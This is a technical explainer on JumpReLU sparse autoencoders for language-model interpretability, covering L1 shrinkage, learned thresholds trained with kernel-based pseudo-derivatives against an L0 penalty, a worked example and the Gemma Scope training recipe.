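# JumpReLU sparse autoencoders: training learned thresholds against an L0 penalty

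## What a sparse autoencoder does and why a threshold helps

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can inspect. The JumpReLU SAE, which a Google DeepMind team introduced in July 2024, differs from the earlier design in the function that determines which parts count as present and in the quantity that training penalises.

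A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, called the activation vector. The individual entries of that vector, called neurons, are hard for a person to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest this happens because of superposition, in which the model represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activation vectors. This can work because only a few features occur on any one token. If this hypothesis is right, an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the SAE's job is to recover that list.

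### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. The encoder turns it into $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad f = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i$$

Each of the $M$ entries is a latent, and $M$ is the width of the SAE. Latent $i$ has pre-activation $z_i$ and activation $f_i$. The direction it adds to the reconstruction is $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and a latent fires on a token when its activation is nonzero.

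The number of latents in an SAE varies widely. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

Training has two aims, that few latents fire and that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$. At a fixed width these normally conflict, so the loss function adds them with a weight:

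$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

Here $S$ penalizes activations that are not sparse, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for more sparsity. An SAE can be sparse and reconstruct well without being useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly if its latents were spread densely through the space, but nobody would learn anything from it.

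### How researchers measure an SAE

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. It measures sparsity, and lower is sparser.

Researchers commonly measure faithfulness in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that does no better than predicting the mean scores 1. FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, but some affect the model's predictions far more than others. Researchers therefore also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the language model, run the later layers, and record the delta LM loss, which is the increase in the model's prediction loss.

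Some older papers convert this into a percentage of "loss recovered", where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0% and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. The percentage makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the activations can destroy the model's predictions. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

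A dead latent is one that almost never fires, usually defined as firing on fewer than about one token in ten million. Dead latents take up width and contribute nothing. In runs without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died.

### The L1 penalty and its two costs

L0 is the obvious choice for $S$, but gradient descent can't minimize it directly because it is a count. A small change in a weight nearly always leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero. Early SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used the L1 norm instead. Their activation function was ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so the L1 norm was the sum of all the activations. L1 has a usable gradient, but it penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires.

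The first cost is shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of latent activations. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, work it out for the simplest possible SAE. There is one feature in one dimension, with strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, and one latent with decoder weight 1. Let $a$ be the latent's activation when the feature is present. Training minimises

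$$(a-1)^2 + \lambda a$$

which has its minimum at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ the latent gives half the true value, even though a perfect reconstruction was available. The same calculation for a feature of strength $g$ gives $g - \lambda/2$. Every feature loses the same absolute amount, so weak features lose proportionally more, and one with strength below $\lambda/2$ disappears.

Wright and Sharkey measured this effect in Pythia-70m, a small open language model, by training ReLU SAEs on each layer and comparing the length of the reconstruction with the length of the input. The ratio averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 in every layer but the last. These ratios somewhat overstate the problem, because an SAE that misses part of its input at random also gives reconstructions that are too short. When they retrained the decoder without the penalty and kept the same active latents, the ratio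 in those layers rose to between 0.92 and 0.98. Retraining therefore recovered roughly half to four-fifths of the missing length, depending on the layer.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use a cleaner measure, the factor by which all the reconstructions should be divided to minimise the squared error. A factor of 1 means no bias, and anything lower means shrinkage. For ReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the factor was 0.87 in a run with an L0 of 46 and 0.77 in one with a stronger penalty and an L0 of 10. Shrinkage gets worse at higher sparsity, the regime people care about most.

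The same paper tested whether scaling the activations back up after L1 training would be enough, by freezing a trained ReLU SAE's directions and learning only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the performance gap to the paper's own design, which splits the encoder into a gate and a magnitude estimate. The paper concludes that much of that design's benefit came from better encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling cannot change.

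The second problem with the L1 penalty is that training can reduce it without making the latents sparser. Halving a latent's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder direction $d_i$ leaves the product $f_i d_i$ unchanged. The reconstruction is identical and exactly the same latents fire, but the L1 penalty on that latent is halved. Training can repeat this rescaling until the penalty is close to zero and no longer enforces sparsity.

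Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a softer fix, in which the decoder lengths are free but the penalty takes them into account:

$$S(f) = \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

Halving $f_i$ and doubling $d_i$ now changes nothing. After training, one can still scale every direction to length 1 without changing the outputs, by dividing $d_i$ by its length and multiplying the latent's encoder weights and bias by that length. Neither fix addresses shrinkage, which the Anthropic team listed as something still to improve.

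Both problems come from penalising the size of feature activations when the goal is to have few active features. A penalty on L0, the number of active features, would avoid both if there were a way to train with it.

### What a threshold adds

ReLU also causes shrinkage, in addition to the L1 penalty. The encoder detects each feature crudely, by taking a weighted sum of the activation vector. Because there are many more latents than dimensions, the latents' directions overlap and other features add to the sum. A latent's pre-activation is therefore often slightly positive when its own feature is absent.

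The JumpReLU function deals with this by means of a threshold $\theta > 0$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own threshold $\theta$. An example adapted from a toy model in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, shows how JumpReLU differs from ReLU. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is about 1.0 when its feature is present and anywhere up to 0.3 when it is absent.

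| Activation function | Output, feature present | Output, feature absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 1.0 | up to 0.3 (fires falsely) |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |

Plain ReLU gets the magnitude right but lets false positives through. These activations are small, but they raise L0 substantially because L0 counts an activation of 0.05 the same as one of 5. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, a false firing rate of one in a thousand adds about 131 active latents to every token. Lowering a latent's bias by 0.3 removes its false positives but also subtracts 0.3 from every correct activation. This is also shrinkage, and it would happen even without an L1 penalty.

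Stretching $d_i$ by a factor of 1/0.7 in the decoder would correct the shrinkage only if the feature always had strength 1.0, but real features vary in strength. With the stretched decoder, a pre-activation of 2.0 comes out as about 2.4 and one of 0.5 as about 0.3. A ReLU latent with a lowered bias can therefore be right at only one strength, and *ProLU* (Taggart, 2024) used this observation to argue for a threshold in place of a bias. JumpReLU gives the correct value at 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0.

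The example is simpler than real cases because its two ranges of pre-activation do not overlap. When the ranges overlap, any threshold either misses some weak occurrences of the feature or admits some strong false ones. The best threshold depends on how much reduction in reconstruction error justifies one more active latent. It differs between latents, which is the argument for learning the thresholds during training.

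An easier alternative is to train an ordinary ReLU SAE and prune its small activations afterwards. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge in the gated SAE paper that this might close part of the gap between ReLU SAEs and designs with a built-in threshold. It would not remove the L1 penalty's effect on magnitudes and directions. They also mention a drawback of any function with a jump. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients, which approximate an integral along a path in small steps, become less reliable when the path crosses the jump.

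### Where the function came from

The JumpReLU function is about ten years older than its use on language models. In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) trained autoencoders on images and noticed that the hidden units' biases kept becoming strongly negative. They argued that each unit's activation determined both whether the unit took part in a reconstruction and how much it contributed, and that a negative bias helped with the first at the expense of the second. Their TRec function, which is the same as JumpReLU, separates these two roles. They did not learn the threshold but set it to 1.0 for all units in most of their experiments, and they removed it at test time.

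The name comes from Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, who used the function for a different purpose. They swapped it into trained image classifiers so that small adversarial changes to a picture would fall below the threshold and have less effect. They usually used one threshold for the whole network, tuned by hand on validation data. In one test on an adversarially trained classifier, the swap raised accuracy under attack from 60% to 70%.

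In April 2024, Taggart's ProLU applied the idea to SAEs for language models, with a learned threshold for each latent. The true gradient for the threshold is zero, so Taggart substituted an invented one, and kept the L1 penalty. These SAEs beat ReLU SAEs on the trade-off between L0 and prediction loss, but Taggart was not sure why. The post raises the possibility that consistent magnitudes contributed little to the improvement, and that the invented gradients happened to point more towards low L0 than the L1 gradient did.

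In July 2024 Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped L1 altogether. Their JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold for each latent and a penalty on L0 itself. With $H$ for the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, the activations and the loss are

$$f_i = z_i\, H(z_i - \theta_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

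The threshold $\theta_i$ occurs twice here, both times inside a step function. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, computes how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the latent from the example has a pre-activation of 1.0 and its threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.31, the latent still fires, its activation is still 1.0, and the count is the same. On a token where the pre-activation is 0.1, the latent is inactive before and after. The loss changes only if a pre-activation lies between the old threshold and the new one, and then it jumps, which gives no usable derivative. The encoder and decoder weights can still learn from the reconstruction error, but the computed gradient for $\theta_i$ is zero on practically every token, so ordinary training would leave each threshold at its initial value.

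## How a threshold without a gradient is trained

Training aims to lower the expected loss, which is the average over all the activation vectors the language model might produce. The loss on any one token matters only as a sample of that average. Although the loss on one token is flat in $\theta$ except for a jump, the expected loss changes smoothly with $\theta$, so its slope can be used to train the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived a formula for that slope and a way to estimate it from a batch with little compute.

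### Why the average has a slope

For a single latent on one token, the L0 penalty depends on $H(z-\theta)$, which is 1 while $\theta$ is below the pre-activation $z$ and drops to 0 once $\theta$ passes it. Pre-activations differ across tokens, so the drops happen at different values of $\theta$, and the average over many tokens declines gradually as $\theta$ rises. If 2% of tokens have a pre-activation above 0.30 and 1.9% have one above 0.31, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the average L0 by 0.001, although nothing changes on 99.9% of tokens.

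The slope of that average is $-p(\theta)$, where $p$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation. The share of tokens whose pre-activation lies in a small interval at $\theta$ is about $p(\theta)$ times the interval's width, so the density in the example is about 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

Backpropagation misses this slope because it differentiates on each token before averaging. The order matters for step functions, though not for smooth ones. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) point out the same mismatch for networks whose activations take only a few values, in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*.

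### The derivative of the expected loss

The reconstruction error also depends on $\theta$. Let $r$ be the part of $x$ that remains after subtracting the decoder bias and the contributions of all the other latents. If the latent is off, the squared error is $\lVert r\rVert^2$. If it is on, the error is $\lVert r - z\,d\rVert^2$ and the latent also costs $\lambda$. Leaving out the other latents' penalties, the loss is

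$$\lVert r\rVert^2 + H(z-\theta)\left[\lVert r - z\,d\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2 + \lambda\right]$$

Now raise $\theta$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The latent switches off on the tokens whose pre-activation lies between $\theta$ and $\theta+\delta$, which make up a share $p(\theta)\,\delta$ of all tokens. On each of them the bracket disappears from the loss. Dividing the total change by $\delta$ gives

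$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert r\rVert^2 - \lVert r-\theta d\rVert^2 \,\big|\, z=\theta\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p(\theta)$$

The vertical bar means that the average runs only over tokens with $z=\theta$. The difference of squares expands to $2\theta\, d\cdot\left(r - \tfrac12\theta d\right)$, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues write it more compactly:

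$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I \mid z=\theta] - \lambda\big)\,p(\theta), \qquad I = 2\theta\, d\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

The compact form is correct only if $\hat{x}$ contains half of the latent's contribution when $z=\theta$ exactly. This means setting $H(0)=\tfrac12$, a value that the definition of the step function did not specify.

The term $\mathbb{E}[I \mid z=\theta]$ is the increase in reconstruction error when the latent turns off on a token at the threshold. The formula subtracts $\lambda$, the penalty removed by turning the latent off. If the increase in error is larger than $\lambda$, the derivative is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold, so the latent fires more often. If $\lambda$ is larger, the threshold rises. The density $p(\theta)$ scales the result by how common tokens at the threshold are.

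$I$ can be negative, because a latent that fires when its feature is absent makes the reconstruction worse. The latent in the earlier example has false positives up to 0.3 and true positives near 1.0. If its decoder direction $d$ has length 1 and its threshold starts at 0.2, every token at the margin is a false positive. If $r$ also has no component along $d$ on these tokens, $I = -\theta^2 = -0.04$. Silencing the latent there improves the reconstruction and removes the penalty $\lambda$, so the threshold rises. Once it passes 0.3, there are no tokens near it and $p(\theta)$ is zero, so it stops just above the false positives, with no gradient to move it towards the middle of the gap.

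### Where an isolated latent settles

The formula has a simple solution in one idealised case. Suppose the latent's direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with those of the other active latents, and suppose its encoder is exact, so that $z$ equals the true amount of $d$ in the input. Then $d\cdot r = z$, and at the margin $I = 2\theta^2 - \theta^2 = \theta^2$. The derivative becomes

$$(\theta^2 - \lambda)\,p(\theta)$$

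This is zero at $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$. Training lowers a threshold above that value and raises one below it, so the threshold settles there as long as there are tokens to move it. With $\lambda = 0.09$, it settles at 0.3.

The same rule follows without calculus. Dropping an activation of size $z$ adds $z^2$ to the squared error and removes $\lambda$ from the penalty, so the activation is worth keeping exactly when $z^2 > \lambda$. Signal processing has long used this rule, called hard thresholding. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) derive the JumpReLU function from it, as the best nonnegative code under an L0 penalty. Their threshold is $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ because they halve the squared error. The same calculation with an L1 penalty gives $\max(z-\lambda, 0)$, which is shrinkage again.

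The isolated latent also shows why $H(0)=\tfrac12$ matters. With $H(0)=0$, the compact formula would give $I = 2\theta^2$ and a resting point of $\sqrt{\lambda/2}$, or 0.21 in the example. With $H(0)=1$, it would give $I=0$, and the threshold would keep rising as long as any tokens had pre-activations at it. Only ½ agrees with the direct argument. The convention makes no practical difference when running the SAE, since a pre-activation almost never equals its threshold exactly. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) notes this about the hard-thresholding function in general. The convention does affect the derivative, which is an average over exactly the tokens whose pre-activations equal the threshold.

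Each latent needs its own threshold because real latents overlap and their encoders make mistakes. If all latents were isolated, they would all have the same threshold. In general, a threshold settles where $\mathbb{E}[I \mid z=\theta] = \lambda$. Suppose that half of the tokens with $z=\theta$ contain the feature at strength $\theta$ and the other half don't contain it at all. The gains on the first half cancel the losses on the second, so the average of $I$ is zero, which is below $\lambda$, and the threshold must rise. At the same $\lambda$, a latent with a noisy encoder therefore needs a higher threshold than one with a clean encoder.

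So $\sqrt\lambda$ helps explain the mechanism but predicts learned thresholds poorly. It implies that a weaker penalty, which gives a higher L0, should lower the thresholds. But *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that the average threshold rose with L0 in JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs are not a clean test of the formula, because they used Anthropic's training method, in which gradients also pass through the threshold to the other weights. The encoder biases rose too, and the paper suggests that the higher thresholds may partly offset the higher biases.

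### Estimating the derivative from a batch

The formula can't be evaluated directly. It needs the density at $\theta$ and an average over tokens with $z$ exactly equal to $\theta$, and a finite batch practically never contains one. Statisticians have a standard answer to this, which is to use the samples nearby. A kernel density estimate (KDE) of $p(\theta)$ from $N$ tokens is

$$\hat{p}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{z_\alpha-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

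The kernel $K$ is a bump centred on zero with area 1, and the bandwidth $\varepsilon$ sets its width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a rectangle, which is 1 when its argument is between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere. With this kernel, the sum counts the tokens whose pre-activation is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold. Dividing the count by $N$ gives the share of tokens in the window, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ turns that share into a density.

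The same device estimates an average at the margin. To estimate $\mathbb{E}[I \mid z=\theta]\,p(\theta)$, weight each token in the window by its value of $I$. Putting the two parts together gives an estimate of the whole derivative:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} \big(I_\alpha - \lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{z_\alpha-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The kernel's shape seems to matter little. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabola-shaped) kernels on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the curves of fidelity against sparsity hardly changed.

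### The pseudo-derivatives

Backpropagation can compute $\hat g$ for every latent if we replace two derivatives that would otherwise be zero. This is easier than computing $\hat g$ by hand and passing it to the optimiser.

A rule of this kind is a straight-through estimator (STE). The forward pass keeps the true step function, and the backward pass substitutes another derivative. The name comes from *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), which credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Their version treats the step as the identity function in the backward pass, so the gradient passes straight through. They call it "clearly a biased estimator" and say it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but that this is not guaranteed for more layers. They tested it on handwritten digits,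 using a network in which one part switched the units of another part on and off, with about 10% on at a time. The straight-through version had the lowest test error of the methods they compared, at 1.39%.

JumpReLU SAEs need two pseudo-derivatives, one for the activation $f$ and one for the step $H$ in the penalty. With ð to tell them from real derivatives, and $K$ short for the kernel's value at $(z-\theta)/\varepsilon$, they are

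$$\frac{\eth f}{\eth\theta} = -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K, \qquad \frac{\eth H}{\eth\theta} = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K$$

The true derivative of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is an infinitely narrow spike whose area equals the height of the jump. The pseudo-derivatives spread this spike over a window of width $\varepsilon$ and keep its area. They are negative because raising the threshold switches latents off. They differ by a factor of $\theta$ because switching off a latent at the threshold lowers the number of active latents by 1 and that latent's activation by $\theta$.

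The proof that these rules produce $\hat g$ takes one application of the chain rule. The reconstruction error depends on $\theta$ through the activation $f$, and its derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2\,d\cdot(x-\hat x)$, which equals $-I/\theta$. The pseudo-gradient on one token is therefore

$$\left(-\frac{I}{\theta}\right)\left(-\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K\right) + \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\right) = \frac{I-\lambda}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

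Averaging this over the batch gives $\hat g$ exactly. Training with the two pseudo-derivatives is therefore gradient descent on the thresholds with a kernel estimate of the true slope. Taggart invented a gradient for ProLU without such a derivation.

The scheme is still in use. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains SAEs on medical text, uses both pseudo-derivatives unchanged, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains its thresholds against the same L0 loss with a kernel bandwidth.

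### A batch worked by hand

Suppose the isolated latent from before has $\theta = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.09$, and the batch has five tokens. The window runs from 0.4 to 0.6. When the latent is off, the reconstruction lacks its contribution, so $d\cdot(x-\hat x) = z$ and $I = 2\theta z$, which equals $z$ here. When it is on, the reconstruction has no error along $d$, so $I = 0$.

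| Pre-activation | Latent fires? | In the window? | I | I − λ, if in the window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | no | no | 0.05 | – |
| 0.20 | no | no | 0.20 | – |
| 0.45 | no | yes | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.55 | yes | yes | 0 | −0.09 |
| 1.10 | yes | no | 0 | – |

The two contributions add up to 0.27, and the divisor $N\varepsilon$ is 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the gradient is 0.27. Because the gradient is positive, the threshold falls. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would move it from 0.5 to 0.473, toward this latent's resting point of 0.3.

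The token at 0.55 contributes only the penalty, although switching the latent off there would increase the squared error by 0.30. The token at 0.45 contributes 0.45, although switching the latent on there would reduce the squared error by only 0.20. The first value is too low and the second too high, but their average, 0.225, is close to the true value of $\theta^2 = 0.25$ at the margin. The estimate depends on having roughly equal numbers of tokens on both sides of the threshold, and it is unreliable for a single token.

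If training used only these five tokens repeatedly, the threshold would fall until it passed 0.45. The window would then end below 0.55, so the token at 0.45 would be the only one inside it. The latent would fire on that token, $I$ would be zero, and the penalty would raise the threshold again. The threshold would hover around 0.45 and never approach 0.3. In a real run, each batch brings new tokens, and the average over many batches moves the threshold.

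### Two relatives of the method

Yin and colleagues asked why following a substitute gradient should lower the loss. They studied a network simple enough to write down the expected loss exactly, with two linear layers, a step function between them and Gaussian inputs. They proved that the average update points downhill on the expected loss when the substitute is the derivative of ReLU or of a ReLU capped at 1. If the substitute is the derivative of the identity function, the update is not zero at some local minima, so it can push training away from them.

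They saw the same problem in practice. A ResNet-20 image classifier with 4-bit activations, trained on CIFAR-10, reached 91% accuracy when the substitute derivative came from the capped ReLU, 87% with the plain ReLU and 54% with the identity. When they continued training the two better networks with the identity and a tiny learning rate, the training loss went up. So a substitute derivative can't be chosen arbitrarily, even if its sign is sensible. The guarantee for the JumpReLU threshold covers fewer parameters than the one they proved, but it is stronger, because $\hat g$ approaches the true slope as the number of tokens grows and the window narrows.

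Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, used a different method to train against an L0 penalty. They wanted to remove weights from a network, so their L0 counted nonzero weights, whereas an SAE's counts active latents. They multiplied each weight by a random gate and penalised the probability that the gate was nonzero. That probability is a smooth function of the gate's parameters, so they could minimise it with ordinary gradients. To get exact zeros, they drew each gate's value from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, then clipped it to between 0 and 1. They considered a straight-through estimator but rejected it because its gradients are biased.

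Both methods differentiate an average over something random. Louizos and colleagues add the randomness themselves, so they know its distribution and can calculate the probability that a gate is open exactly. In a JumpReLU SAE, the randomness comes from the data, because the pre-activation $z$ varies from token to token, and the probability that the gate is open is $P(z>\theta)$. The forward pass needs no added noise, so the SAE behaves the same way in training as in use. However, the density $p$ of $z$ is unknown, so the method has to estimate it, which brings back some of the bias that Louizos and colleagues wanted to avoid.

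### What the L0 penalty doesn't train

Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the pseudo-derivatives to $\theta$ only. The step function in the penalty passes no gradient back to the pre-activation, so the L0 penalty directly trains only the thresholds. The encoder weights, encoder bias and decoder train on reconstruction error alone, and only through latents that are active on the token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare this to TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest pre-activations and set the rest to zero, and whose weights also train only to reconstruct.

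Training the encoder this way keeps the penalty from causing shrinkage, but it leaves the encoder's gradient incomplete. Raising a latent's encoder bias by 0.01 raises all its pre-activations by 0.01, which switches the latent on for exactly the tokens that lowering $\theta$ by 0.01 would add. Tokens crossing the threshold therefore contribute a term to the expected loss's slope in the bias, equal and opposite to its slope in $\theta$. The method accounts for these crossings when it updates the threshold but not when it updates the bias. For the bias, this omission does little harm in the end, because the missing term is also zero once the threshold converges.

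For the encoder weights, the missing term multiplies each marginal token's contribution by its activation vector $x$. It can remain nonzero even when the plain average is zero, if the marginal tokens that should activate the feature differ systematically from those that shouldn't. A complete gradient would turn the encoder direction towards the first group and away from the second. The encoder learns nothing from this difference under the published scheme, but a later variant from Anthropic sends the sparsity gradient to the encoder as well.

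### Where the estimate is biased

The threshold's own gradient is also only approximate when the window has a finite width. Kernel estimates work best for quantities that vary smoothly, but $I$ jumps at the threshold because the latent's contribution enters $\hat x$ all at once. The estimate is still correct in the limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, because a symmetric window takes half its weight from each side of the jump, which gives the same answer as $H(0)=\tfrac12$. The jump does slow convergence, since the bias shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon^2$, as it would for a smooth quantity.

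For the isolated latent, if pre-activations are spread evenly across the window, $I$ is zero in the upper half and averages $2\theta(\theta-\varepsilon/4)$ in the lower half, so the overall average is $\theta^2 - \varepsilon\theta/4$ instead of $\theta^2$. In the worked batch, this gives 0.225 instead of 0.25. The threshold then settles about $\varepsilon/8$ too high, at 0.326 instead of 0.3. Where the density falls steeply across the window, the lower half contains more tokens than the upper half, and the error can have the opposite sign.

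A smaller $\varepsilon$ narrows the window, which reduces the bias but increases the noise because fewer tokens fall inside. If one token in a thousand falls in the window, a batch of 4,096 contains about four of them, and that count alone varies randomly by around 50%. Halving the window leaves about two, each with twice the weight.

Implementation can add further errors. If a threshold falls below $\varepsilon/2$, the window extends below zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues first apply a ReLU to the pre-activations to keep negative ones out of the estimate, but this doesn't quite work with their rectangle kernel. The ReLU sets all negative pre-activations to 0, which is inside the window when $\theta < \varepsilon/2$, so they all count towards the estimate. Most of them add a negative term to the gradient, which pushes the threshold back up, so $\varepsilon/2$ acts as a soft floor.

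The pseudocode in the same paper has a second discrepancy. In the text, the step function in the L0 penalty takes the pre-activations, but the code passes it the activations after the JumpReLU. A latent just below its threshold then becomes 0, which normally lies outside the window, so it adds nothing to the penalty's gradient. In the worked batch, the token at 0.45 would contribute 0.45 instead of 0.36, and the gradient would be 0.36 instead of 0.27. Averaged over many tokens, the penalty acts on the thresholds with about half its nominal strength, and the isolated latent settles near $\sqrt{\lambda/2}$. Anyone who tunes $\lambda$ by trial will compensate for the factor of two without noticing, but a $\lambda$ copied from an implementation that passes pre-activations will give a different L0 in one that passes activations.

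## Setting up a training run step by step

Google DeepMind introduced its training recipe together with the JumpReLU SAE and has changed it little since. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used it to train an open collection of more than 400 SAEs on the Gemma 2 language models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) used it again for Gemma 3.

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
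| Input scale | mean squared length 1 |
| Decoder directions | random at the start, length 1 throughout |
| Encoder at the start | transpose of the decoder |
| Biases at the start | 0 |
| Starting threshold and bandwidth | 0.001 each |
| Optimiser | Adam, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.999 |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵, after a 1,000-step warm-up |
| Batch | 4,096 tokens |
| Warm-up of λ | 10,000 steps (50,000 in Gemma Scope 2) |
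| Length of training | 4 to 16 billion tokens |

### Preparing the activations

Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on sequences of 1,024 tokens and kept the activation vector of every token except padding, start-of-text and end-of-text tokens. Neighbouring tokens have related activations, so they shuffled the vectors in buckets of about a million. They guess that a more thorough shuffle would not help much, but they did not check.

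Gemma Scope stored the activation vectors on disk, which took about 100 TiB for 8 billion tokens from one site in Gemma 2 9B. The paper estimates that storing them for 10 to 100 days is at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Generating activations during training makes more sense for someone who already knows which settings to run.

The next step is to divide every vector by one constant $C$, chosen so that the mean squared length is 1. Raw lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers, so without scaling every layer would need its own search for $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$. If one layer's activations are ten times longer than another's, the squared error is a hundred times larger but L0 is the same, so the same $\lambda$ is in effect a hundred times weaker. The window around the threshold, set by $\varepsilon$, is also ten times narrower relative to the pre-activations.

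Anthropic instead scales vectors to an average length of about $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries. Converting settings from DeepMind's scale to Anthropic's means multiplying $\lambda$ by $n$, and $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 1{,}024$, a $\lambda$ of 0.001 becomes about 1, and a bandwidth $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 becomes 0.032.

### Initialising the weights

The decoder directions start out random, with length 1. The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, so each latent initially detects the direction it writes. After that, the two matrices train separately.

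Two operations per step keep the decoder directions at length 1. Before the Adam update, the code removes the part of each direction's gradient parallel to that direction, since that part would only change the direction's length. After the update, it rescales each direction to length 1.

The constraint on decoder norms originally closed a loophole in the L1 penalty that an L0 penalty doesn't have. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that dropping the constraint left the trade-off between fidelity and sparsity unchanged, though they did not fully explore the consequences. One reason to keep it is that it gives the bandwidth the same meaning for every latent. If a decoder direction doubled in length and its pre-activations halved to compensate, a fixed bandwidth would cover twice as much of their range.

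### The two backward passes

The published pseudocode defines two functions, `step` for the L0 penalty and `jumprelu` for the activations. Their forward passes are exact, and their backward passes use the two pseudo-derivatives from the previous section to compute the threshold's gradient.

`step` returns no gradient for the pre-activation, while `jumprelu` works like ReLU, passing the gradient on only if the latent fires. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the team reports that using pseudo-derivatives for the other parameters as well worked less well than using them only for the threshold.

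The code trains $\log\theta$ and exponentiates it on every forward pass to get the threshold $\theta$. This keeps the threshold positive after every optimiser update. Anthropic's 2025 recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread also uses log thresholds.

With these settings, it is necessary to train $\log\theta$ instead of $\theta$ to keep the threshold positive. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate on every step, however small the gradient is. If the parameter were $\theta$ itself, fifteen downward steps of 7 × 10⁻⁵ would take it from 0.001 to below zero. With $\log\theta$, each step changes the threshold by about 0.007% of its current value.

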